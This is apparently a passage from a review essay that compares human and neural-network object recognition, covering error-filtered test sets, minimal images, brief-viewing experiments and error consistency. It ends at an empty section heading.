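Borji (2023) argued in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* that test sets selected using a network's errors measure its worst case and so underestimate its ability. His alternative contains 8,060 pictures in 36 categories, some from the web and some made by image generators, not selected this way. Ten classifiers averaged about 30% on it, but only about 5% on the ImageNet-A photographs from 11 shared categories. The best classifier scored about 60% on Borji's set and 40% on the ImageNet-A photographs.

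Borji presents D2O as a test of average performance, but he deliberately looked for odd items and included drawings, sculptures and clip art, so the average for ordinary photographs would be higher. His comparison still shows how much the method of selection matters, since the same networks got about six times as many pictures right on one difficult set as on the other.

### The rise in scores

Networks have improved enormously on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Li and colleagues cite a score of 83.7% on ImageNet-A for EfficientNet-L2, the very large network that also did well on rotated objects and video frames. *DINOv3* (2025) compares newer networks:

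| Network | Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | Public collections, no labels | 84.8% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 87.3% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| ViT-22B | Billions with labels | 89.5% | 83.8% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | Billions with captions | 89.1% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | Over a billion, no labels | 88.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | Billions with captions | 89.3% | 89.0% | 80.2% |

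PEcore is the network from *Perception Encoder* (2025). For each network, researchers kept the trained layers fixed and trained one simple final layer on ImageNet's labelled pictures to turn the representation into a label. The procedure for ViT-22B differed slightly, so its scores are only roughly comparable.

PEcore's 89.0% on ImageNet-A nearly matches the graduate students' estimated 90%. In 2019 Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was closing, but for PEcore it was about 9 points. The two gaps are measured slightly differently, because the newer ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 categories, but that can't explain a drop from more than 40 points to 9.

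The first premise of the argument that networks perceive images differently from people requires pictures that people get right and networks get wrong. ImageNet-A has thousands of these for a ResNet-50 but at most about 800 for PEcore, and some of those 800 have wrong labels or show objects that people also miss.

PEcore may still have weaknesses of its own. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and using PEcore as the filter instead would produce a new set on which PEcore scored close to zero. But the rise in accuracy on ImageNet-A shows that most of the original failures were not inherent in neural networks.

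#### More data, larger networks or sharper pictures

These networks differ from the ResNet-50 in several ways, including input size. Researchers tested most of the newer networks on pictures 448 or 512 pixels wide, instead of the usual 224, so small objects kept more of their detail. Larger pictures alone have a limited effect. When Li and colleagues gave them to ResNeXt-101, its score rose only from 5.9% to 7.4%.

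Architecture and training methods account for more of the rise in accuracy on ImageNet-A. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp reached 44.7%, over 40 points more than a ResNet-50, after training only on ImageNet, so more data cannot explain that gain.

Yet no network in these studies that learned only from ImageNet came near 80%. Franca and DINOv2, transformers of the same size class that both learned without labels, differ by only 2.5 points on ImageNet but by 25 on ImageNet-A. Their training pictures may explain much of the larger gap, but their training methods also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pictures.

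*DINOv3* includes a cleaner comparison, in which the researchers trained the same network on four selections of pictures for a shorter time:

| Training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected web pictures | 84.8% | 70.3% |
| Selected for variety | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Selected for similarity to existing datasets | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Training on pictures similar to existing datasets raised accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on ObjectNet. Selecting pictures for variety raised it by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on ObjectNet. This fits the explanation that networks fail on unusual photographs because they have seen too few unusual things. But these effects are small, and even a network trained on unselected pictures reached 70.3% on ObjectNet, far above ResNet-152's 29%. The scale of the training and the size of the network seem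 to matter much more than how engineers select the pictures.

#### Overlap with the training pictures

Some of the newer networks may have been trained on the test photographs, a risk Li and colleagues warned of in 2021. ImageNet-A's pictures came from public websites, and later networks were trained on billions of pictures from the web. A network trained on a test photograph and its caption could give the right label from memory.

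ObjectNet is partly protected against its photographs ending up in training sets. The photographs were not on the web before the project, and Barbu and colleagues forbade anyone to train on them and put a one-pixel red border around each published picture so that others could detect copies. Copies could still have reached later training sets, but scores rose steeply on ObjectNet as well as on ImageNet-A, so copies of ImageNet-A's photographs cannot explain the whole improvement.

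DINOv3's results are a second reason for doubt. Its main training used pictures without captions or labels, largely from public Instagram posts, so even if these included some test photographs, the network would not have learned their labels. It learned labels only from ImageNet's training set, when the researchers trained the final layer. DINOv3 nevertheless scored within about two points of PEcore, which had learned from captions. Having trained on a test photograph might still improve how the network represents it, and only a search for copies in the training data could rule that out.

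Overlap therefore probably plays a small part. Better vision and more data are harder to separate, because a network trained on more varied pictures may really be better at recognising a stingray on a beach.

### Filtered questions for vision-language models

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same idea to questions about photographs. Its makers searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs that CLIP and a similar network, BLIP-2, mismatched, for example by scoring a picture as closer to the other picture's caption than to its own. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two pictures, and the makers kept a question only if two people agreed on the answers. The resulting set has 7,600 combinations of picture, question and answer in English. Rosenfeld and colleagues later used the question set to test the effect of small shifts.

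The strictest score groups two pictures with two questions and counts a group as correct only if all four answers are right. Random guessing would score 6.3%. Three people averaged 92.1%, while GPT-4o scored 39.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.3% and OpenAI's o3 55.1%. The gap between people and o3 is much smaller when each answer is scored separately, at 97.5% for people and 86.1% for o3.

The makers note that they did not target any of the models they tested. But several of the open models, including LLaVA-1.5, use a version of CLIP to process pictures, so the filter was not fully independent of them. Similarly, ImageNet-A was not independent of networks that resemble a ResNet-50.

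Many of the errors seem to arise when the model turns what it has extracted from the picture into an answer. Models often gave the same answer, such as "yes", for both pictures. When the probability threshold for "yes" was adjusted for each group so that the model had to give each answer twice, GPT-4o's score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment gives the model information that a person taking the test does not have, so 75.6% is not a fair measure of its ability. But the increase shows that in many failed groups GPT-4o had given "yes" a higher probability for the right picture than for the wrong one. In Firestone's terms, part of the failure was in the model's performance rather than in what it could tell apart.

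## Experiments on people with cropped, rotated and briefly shown objects

Azulay and Weiss did not test whether people would name an object differently after a one-pixel shift. The belief that people's answers would stay the same therefore rests on what is known about the eye and on experiments with related changes, such as slightly smaller crops.

### Blur and sampling in the eye

The eye also samples images, using a mosaic of cones, the retina's daylight receptors. Fine detail could alias there as it does in a layer with a stride. This hardly happens at the centre of gaze, because the cornea, lens and pupil blur the image before it reaches the cones. By standard estimates, the optics pass almost no detail finer than about 60 cycles per degree of visual angle, and the central cones are packed at about 120 per degree, which is just enough to satisfy the Nyquist condition.

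Suppose a picture 224 pixels wide fills 8 degrees of a person's visual field. The finest stripes it can show have 14 cycles per degree, well below the limit set by the cone mosaic, and a one-pixel shift moves the picture on the retina by the width of about four central cones. Individual cones then receive different light, but the mosaic loses no detail. People's eyes drift by more than this even when they stare at a single spot, so images constantly shift by this amount on the retina, and the objects in them don't seem to change identity.

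This protection weakens away from the centre of gaze. The cones and the nerve cells that carry their signals to the brain are further apart there, but the eye's optics blur the image only slightly more. Fine stripes can then alias, and people may notice the stripes but misjudge their direction.

Even at the centre of the visual field, the eye's blur alone can't guarantee a stable answer. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which a nonlinearity undoes the benefit of blurring, and the brain has many nonlinear stages after the retina. The eye's optics remove one cause of instability, but only experiments can show how stable people's answers are.

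### Minimal images

People's recognition can also drop sharply after a small change to an image. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, repeatedly cropped pictures of whole objects or lowered their resolution, by 20% at each step, for as long as at least half of the participants could still name the object. The last recognisable version is called a minimal image. Minimal images are typically about 15 pixels across, so the next step removes only about three rows and columns.

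The recognition gap measures how sharply recognition falls at that step:

recognition gap = share of people who recognise the minimal image − share who recognise its reduced version

The gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision algorithms tested on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the algorithms lacked.

That comparison is flawed because the crops lay exactly at the limit of what people could recognise. This almost guaranteed a large gap for people, but an algorithm's limit could lie elsewhere. To correct this, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the search with a network in place of the participants. They used BagNet-33, which bases its answers on patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so can label very small crops.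 They kept reducing each picture until the network's score for the correct label fell below 0.5.

On Ullman and colleagues' original pictures, the network's average gap was 0.99, even though Funke and colleagues used a stricter definition that compared each minimal image with the best recognised of its reduced versions rather than the worst. The human and network gaps are not quite on the same scale, since the first compares shares of a group of people and the second compares one network's confidence scores. But the result removes the supposed contrast between a sharp collapse in people and a gradual decline in machines.

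Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, found similar drops in small colour photographs converted to grey. They trained 16 networks, one for each patch size from the full 32 by 32 pixels down to 2 by 2. For 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the correct label fell by more than 0.5 between one patch size and the next. Some of that drop may come from differences between the networks.

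### Fragile crops in networks

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a network every possible square crop of a photograph and recorded which ones it labelled correctly. They then compared each crop with its neighbours, which were either one pixel to the side or two pixels smaller. Under their loose definition, a crop was fragile if the network was right about it and wrong about at least one neighbour, or the reverse. Their strict definition, which is closer to Ullman and colleagues' minimal images, required every neighbour to change the result.

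The researchers tested VGG-16, Inception and ResNet on 500 ImageNet photographs. ResNet was the most fragile. When they shrank its crops by two pixels, nearly 8% of crops a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side were fragile by the loose definition, and about 0.4% were by the strict one. Almost 2% of crops four fifths as wide as that side were also fragile by the loose definition. People's minimal images, by contrast, occur only when very little of the object is visible.

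About half of these changes turned a wrong answer into a right one. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five, so for some fragile crops the right label may have moved only between fifth and sixth place.

A realistic shift moves the crop sideways, which changes its contents at the edges. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether this matters by enlarging the pooling regions of a small network until they covered the whole picture. For 12-pixel pictures placed on a black background, the share of one-pixel shifts that changed the label fell from 75% to 10%. For 12-pixel crops, about 65% remained fragile. Making a network insensitive to an object's position therefore does little to make it insensitive to changes at the border.

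#### The same crops shown to people

Srivastava and colleagues tested people on 40 pairs of crops, drawn at random from those in which shrinking the crop by two pixels had made it unrecognisable to a network. They showed the two versions to separate groups of 20 people online, who chose from ten broad categories such as "dog" or "boat". The share of correct answers differed between the two versions by an average of 14.5 percentage points, compared with a difference of 56 points in the network's confidence.

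This is close to a direct test of the claim that people would not notice such changes, and it supports the claim. The human difference may even be an overestimate. If 14.5 is the average size of the differences, regardless of which version people did better on, chance could explain most of it, because two groups of 20 equally skilled people would typically differ by 10 to 13 points when their true accuracy is between 50% and 80%.

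However, the choice of pairs favoured people, because every pair was one on which the network had failed and nobody had searched for pairs that people would fail on. Ullman and colleagues did search for such pairs, and on the resulting minimal images people's answers were much less consistent than the algorithms'.

It would be better to compare how many fragile crops people and the network have in the same photographs. Srivastava and colleagues did this for six of Ullman and colleagues' pictures and found an average of 13.4 per picture for the network and 5.3 for people. The two sets overlapped by less than 6%. People's fragile crops centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while many of the network's contained mostly background. The counts are only a rough guide, because the researchers tested the network on every crop, while the human search continued only from crops that people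 still recognised and so could have missed some.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested a network modelled on the eye. It received the centre of a picture at full resolution and the whole picture at half resolution. It had fewer fragile crops than an ordinary network, but still many more than they would expect of people.

### How long minimal images take to recognise

People recognise minimal images slowly. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, showed ten such images to 332 students for different lengths of time. In some conditions a scrambled version of the picture, called a mask, followed immediately, because the visual system otherwise retains an image after it leaves the screen. The students had unlimited time to answer.

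| Time on screen | Recognised, with mask | Recognised, without mask |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 18% | 45% |
| 500 ms | 45% | 48% |
| 1,000 ms | 50% | 59% |
| 2,000 ms | 60% | 59% |
| Until the student answered | – | 69% |

With a mask, students recognised 3% of the minimal images after 100 milliseconds and none after 50. Another group of students, also tested with a mask, recognised 73% of the whole objects after 50 milliseconds and 99% after 200.

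The contrast was even clearer for slightly larger crops. Students recognised 93% of them with unlimited time, but only 34% when the crops were shown for 200 milliseconds and followed by a mask. Whether these crops seem easy or nearly unrecognisable therefore depends on how long people can look at them.

Benoni and colleagues doubt that eye movements explain the delay, because the pictures were small and appeared at the centre of gaze. They suggest that the brain first guesses what the object is and then checks the guess against the parts in the picture, such as the tie and jacket in a crop of a man's suit. A whole object contains enough redundant information to make this check unnecessary. The experiment fits that explanation but does not test it, since the researchers varied only what the students saw and for how long.

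### Unusual poses at 40 and 150 milliseconds

Ollikka and colleagues varied how long people saw whole objects in unusual poses. They used 147 computer-generated pictures of 51 objects, each upright or rotated, without a background. Twelve people saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds each, and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. After each picture, half a second of flickering coloured noise appeared as a mask, and the participants then chose between two labels. Afterwards they saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

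The table compares people's scores with the networks'. SWAG, the most accurate of the five image classifiers on rotated objects, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. SigLIP is a successor to CLIP.

| Who or what answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
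| SWAG | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

After correcting for lucky guesses between the two labels, people recognised about 40% of the rotated objects when they saw them for 40 milliseconds, 77% at 150 milliseconds and 98% with no time limit. Most of the gain came within the first 150 milliseconds, before people have time to move their eyes to another part of the object.

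The score without a time limit may have been somewhat higher because people had already seen the pictures once and could see the two labels from the start. Ollikka and colleagues expect any benefit from the earlier showing to be negligible because the task was so easy.

#### Where people and networks went wrong

People shown rotated objects for 40 milliseconds scored almost the same as the five classifiers. But the classifiers did far worse on the poses chosen because EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified them (54.2%) than on the other poses (80.0%), whereas people did about equally well on both at every viewing time.

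The match at 40 milliseconds therefore depends on how many difficult poses the researchers included. They reported that EfficientNet-L2 fails on 14.5% of random poses. At that rate, the five classifiers would score about 76% on a set of random poses, and about 73% if the rate were twice as high. Both scores are higher than people's score at 40 milliseconds and well below their score at 150 milliseconds.

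Ollikka and colleagues then looked at individual errors. The networks mislabelled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people judged it correctly from its overall structure even when it was shown for only 40 milliseconds. The networks correctly labelled a rotated jellyfish, but many people chose "lampshade", possibly because such a short display left them with only a general impression of shape and colour. The researchers infer that people rely more on structure and networks more on detail, but they base this on examples and say that a proper test would have to change the objects' surfaces separately from their shapes. Error consistency was higher between networks than between networks and people.

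Reversing the order of the two labels made no difference for the vision-language models. Rewording the question, however, lowered Gemini's score on the hardest pictures from 95% to 91%, so gaps of a few points between models mean little. The 3D objects were available online, and Ollikka and colleagues warn that Gemini's training data may have included them.

An earlier experiment found more agreement between people and networks. Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make object recognition harder*, showed people computer-generated cars, ships, motorcycles and animals for 12.5 or 25 milliseconds, followed by a short blank and a mask. They gave two early convolutional networks the same pictures. Both people and networks had the most difficulty when the object was turned in depth, followed by changes in size, then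 rotation within the picture, then changes in position. The two experiments are compatible, because people and networks may find the same kind of change hardest and still fail on different pictures.

### Minimum viewing time for ordinary photographs

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how long people need to see photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet to recognize the objects in them. They took 4,771 pictures of household objects in 50 categories and cropped them around the object. Online participants saw each picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and then chose from all 50 categories. Seven people saw each picture at each duration. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most of them chose the correct category.

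Most of the photographs were easy for people to recognise, and Mayo and colleagues estimate that such pictures account for nearly 90% of a network's score on these test sets. The two sets were about equally hard for people, though networks do much worse on ObjectNet. Cropping made both sets easier by removing clutter, so the result concerns recognising an object, not finding it.

The next table shows the accuracy of two networks on the same cropped pictures, grouped by how long people needed to recognize each one. The CLIP network is one of the largest public versions of CLIP.

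| Network and pictures | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 94.4% | 95.5% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 80.3% | 79.7% | 62.9% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 98.1% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 72.3% |
| CLIP, ObjectNet | 97.4% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |

Pictures that people take longer to recognize are also harder for networks. Mayo and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 learned these pictures later in training, reached its final answer in later layers, and changed its answer after smaller adversarial changes to the pixels. But these three measures together predicted the correct viewing-time group, out of three, for only 47.7% of pictures, so much of what makes a picture slow for people to recognize remains unexplained.

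Among the pictures people needed to view longest, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 64.7% of those from ImageNet but only 27.0% of those from ObjectNet, though people needed similar viewing times for both. The difference must come from something that affects the network but not people, and an obvious candidate is the network's training on ImageNet photographs. In the same group of pictures, the accuracy of CLIP, which was trained on a much wider range of pictures, was almost the same for both sources.

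The grouping gives people an advantage at long viewing times, because a picture enters the 10-second group only if most people recognised it after 10 seconds, and no similar condition applied to the networks. A separate laboratory test partly deals with this problem. Twelve new participants saw 200 of the pictures and were almost always right after 10 seconds, even on the hardest ones. Online participants scored about 10 points lower, probably because they were more easily distracted.

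Results for the shortest viewing times are less reliable. Many home monitors showed a picture for about twice the intended 17 milliseconds, and accuracy at that duration was half as high in the laboratory as online.

### Which human condition is a fair comparison

An ordinary image classifier passes a picture through its layers once, from first to last. Many researchers therefore compare it with people who see the picture briefly. In the brain, signals seem to travel mainly in one direction for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, before later areas begin to influence earlier ones. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that a mask disrupts this feedback, so a short, masked display should come closest to a single pass.

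Viewing time hardly affects how well people recognize easy pictures. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that people who saw objects for 100 milliseconds reached 92% of the accuracy they had after two seconds. People also did as well on Ollikka and colleagues' upright objects after 150 milliseconds as they did without a time limit. Viewing time does matter for rotated objects, small crops and odd photographs, which researchers use to argue that networks see differently from people.

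Besides preventing feedback, a brief display can deprive people of fine detail, as the jellyfish example suggests, whereas the network always receives every pixel. Noise in the nerve signals also averages out over time, so a longer look gives a person better information even if the brain processes it in the same way. A person's poor score at 40 milliseconds may therefore reflect poorer information as much as fewer steps of processing.

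A single pass can also involve a lot of processing. Funke and colleagues point out that engineers can rewrite any network that loops a fixed number of times as a longer one without loops. A classifier with 150 layers might therefore do in one pass what the brain does by using the same areas repeatedly. The brain has feedback and the classifier does not, but this difference in construction does not necessarily mean that they recognise objects differently. Funke and colleagues advise choosing the viewing time according to the behaviour under study.

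That advice leads to a different viewing condition for each step of the argument for the unlike-perception thesis. The first premise is that a person would get the picture right. People normally look for as long as they need, so unlimited time is the fair test. Given that time, people easily recognize rotated objects but fail to recognize many minimal images. The conclusion is that human and network perception differ in kind. An advantage that people have only after two seconds is weak support for this, because it could come from additional looking. The stretcher and the jellyfish are more relevant, since people's answers differed from the networks' even when people had almost no time to look.

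The Gemini results also suggest that extra time is not the whole explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people who had unlimited time, even though the models were prompted to answer in one or two words and so could not reason in writing first.

*SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) compared people given more time with networks given more computation. 148 people labeled ImageNet photographs when a beep sounded, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared. The picture stayed on the screen until they answered, and they were more accurate when the beep came later. The four networks tested can answer after different amounts of computation, either by looping or by stopping at an earlier layer. A network in which information passes gradually from layer to layer resembled people most closely. The comparison relies on matching the five delays, in order, to five stages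 of computation. The delays also include the time people took to move a mouse and click, so they do not measure how long the visual system worked on the picture.

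## Whether people and networks get the same pictures wrong

People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds scored about as well as five image classifiers, but they failed on different pictures. Accuracy is the share of pictures a system gets right, so it does not show which ones it gets wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore compared people and networks picture by picture in *Beyond accuracy*. They argue that two systems that process pictures the same way should fail on the same ones. Failing on the same pictures does not prove that two systems work the same way, since two sorting programs can use different methods and still produce the same list.

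### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate observers agree about most pictures simply because both are usually right. Error consistency measures how far they agree beyond that. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong is:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the agreement actually observed:

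κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less.

Suppose two observers each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81 and both wrong on one, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. They then share five errors, and each makes another five alone. If they shared no errors, they would agree on 80%, and κ would be −0.11.

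Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show how to interpret κ for two equally accurate observers. If the second observer copies the first on a random share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest, κ equals that share. A κ of 0.44 therefore corresponds to copying on 44% of the pictures.

The measure does not depend on which wrong label an observer gives. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls the same cat an oven, they count as agreeing.

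### What selecting by errors does to the scores

Testing on photographs chosen because a network fails on them can make people look more accurate than the network, even when the two are equally accurate overall. Suppose a person and a network each label 90% of 1,000 photographs correctly, with independent errors. The network fails on 100 photographs, and the person gets 90 of those right. On a test set of those 100, the network scores 0% and the person 90%. A test set of the 100 photographs that the person gets wrong would reverse these scores.

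If a person and a network both have accuracy p, the person's accuracy on the pictures the network gets wrong is p(1 − κ). With p at 90% and κ at 0.44, that is 50%. If they shared every error, it would be 0%. A high human score on a set filtered to the network's failures therefore shows that people do not share most of those errors, but not that people are more accurate overall, because the filter leaves out any pictures that people get wrong and the network gets right.

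ImageNet-A favours people twice over. Filtering with ResNet-50s removed the networks' successes, and choosing clear photographs by hand removed many of people's failures.

The experiments on minimal images are a real example of the reversal. People showed the sharper drop in recognition on crops selected by people, but Funke and colleagues point out that a network showed the sharper drop on crops selected by a machine.

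Networks that were not used to filter ImageNet-A also did badly on it, so networks trained on the same photographs must share many errors that people do not make. The filtering alone could not show this. However, ImageNet-A only covers pictures that networks get wrong and people get right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann looked for both kinds of picture in their experiments, and show examples that most people but few networks got right, as well as examples of the opposite.

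### Outlines, textures and silhouettes

In the main experiments of *Beyond accuracy*, ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". Sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labelled the same pictures. The pictures were 160 line drawings made by an edge detector, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, most of which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For the cue-conflict pictures, an answer was correct if it matched the shape.

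The next table gives average error consistency on the cue-conflict pictures. It adds CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system that includes feedback loops.

| Who is compared | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.331 |
| People with AlexNet | 0.080 |
| People with ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| People with CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 with CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The researchers concluded that people and these networks are "very likely implementing different strategies". CORnet-S behaved almost exactly like an ordinary ResNet-50, despite its feedback loops.

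The low κ values are less informative than they look, because two observers with very different accuracies cannot agree often. The share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong is at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. On the cue-conflict pictures, people averaged about 78% and ResNet-50 scored 18%, so κ could not have exceeded about 0.12, and the measured 0.068 is more than half of that. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, so the limit was about 0.05, and a value near zero shows almost nothing beyond the difference in accuracy.

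The networks scored badly on cue-conflict pictures because they usually went by texture, while people went by shape. Training on photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks can reduce this reliance on texture, because it makes texture an unreliable guide. Among networks with different amounts of such training, consistency with people rose from 0.068 to 0.195 as the share of choices based on shape rose from 21% to 81%.

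The silhouettes are a fairer test, because people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%, which allows a κ of up to about 0.56. On these pictures, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did make errors more like people's.

### Seventeen kinds of altered picture

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of altered pictures. Besides the three earlier kinds, they used sketches, repainted photographs, and pictures changed by noise, blur, low contrast, rotation or false colours. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory, again after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. The scores exclude unaltered pictures and those altered so strongly that people were nearly guessing.

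The table shows some of the results. The figures for people come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which used the same pictures and human answers.

| Observer | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 72% | 0.43 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
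| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

On average, networks trained on more pictures than the standard ImageNet contains made errors more like people's. Training set size had a clearer effect than the choice between convolutional networks and transformers. But Noisy Student, which was also trained on a larger set, made errors less like people's than a ResNet-50 did, even though it was by far the most accurate network.

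The benefit also depended on how the pictures were altered. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures, people were more accurate than the networks, and a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. On the other 12 sets, where the best networks were more accurate than people, greater accuracy did not bring greater error consistency. The limit on κ probably explains part of this pattern, because improving a network brings its accuracy closer to people's only until it matches theirs, and then widens the gap.

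Geirhos and colleagues also compared networks with one another. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two architectures trained on the same photographs, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones, scored only 0.10. The gap was similar on repainted test pictures (0.56 against 0.09) but almost absent on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67).

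Two copies of one architecture can make very different errors because they learned from different pictures. People and networks have also learned from different things, so differences in their errors are weaker evidence that they are different kinds of visual system. The two copies may have come to rely on different features, and in that sense may process pictures differently, but that difference comes from the pictures they learned from.

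### Detail that people do not have time to see

*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier, made errors closer to people's than those of any earlier network, with a κ of 0.31. This may be because a system trained to produce pictures also recognises them in a more human way.

Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, removing fine detail. When they did the same to the pictures for OpenCLIP, which doesn't normally shrink them this far, its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures raised it to 0.37. They did not retrain the network for either test.

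People take in little fine detail in 200 milliseconds. The best blur closely matched decades-old measurements of how well people see detail of different sizes in brief displays. Wolff and colleagues chose the blur's strength by trying several on the test pictures, which could have inflated the result. But a filter taken directly from the older measurements did about as well, at 0.365.

The blur closed more than half of the gap between OpenCLIP and people. Much of the apparent difference in vision therefore came from an incidental limit on the people's input. Some of the gain may have come from matching people's accuracy, since the blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. Wolff and colleagues calculated that consistency with these people can reach at most 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

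### Newer networks and vision-language models

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) altered photographs in ways meant to be rare in the web pictures used to train networks, such as rebuilding them from small tiles of other pictures or covering them with stickers. Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best of the 58 models matched or beat the best person on most of the alterations, but error consistency between people and networks ranged from about 0 to 0.4, much as in the earlier experiments. The researchers concluded that the networks had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The limited consistency may again be partly arithmetic, because a network that makes fewer errors than people cannot share all of theirs. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller version of the test.

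In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues grouped the alterations by how much they lowered people's accuracy, then reanalysed the answers from 2021. People were more consistent with one another than with almost any network. CLIP and similar networks that learn from pictures and text came closest to people under both mild and severe alterations. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did under mild alterations, and less under severe ones.

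Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong label when both were wrong. Under mild alterations, several networks agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Some pictures evidently lead people and networks to the same wrong answer, which would be surprising if the two relied on entirely different features.

For models that answer in text, the evidence comes from tasks other than image classification. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared errors on six tests of reading charts and found that every model's pattern of errors differed from people's much more than people's patterns differed from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tests how models group the parts of a picture, uses a version of error consistency that compares a model's right and wrong answers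 with the share of ten people who were right on each item. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) counts models' errors in describing photographs and finds fewer in newer models, but it does not use error consistency. Nobody appears to have published error consistency results for the leading vision-language models of 2026 on ordinary photographs.

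### How precise the values are

Most of these studies reported κ without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by drawing random samples from the recorded answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ each time. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% interval for a single pair of observers was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 study.

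Averaging over many people and 17 sets of pictures makes the results more reliable. The gap between people and networks remained after the reanalysis, but many of the differences between networks did not. No network's interval was clearly separate from those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the order of BiT-M and SWSL in the table above means little. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against accuracy above 90%.

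### Unaltered photographs

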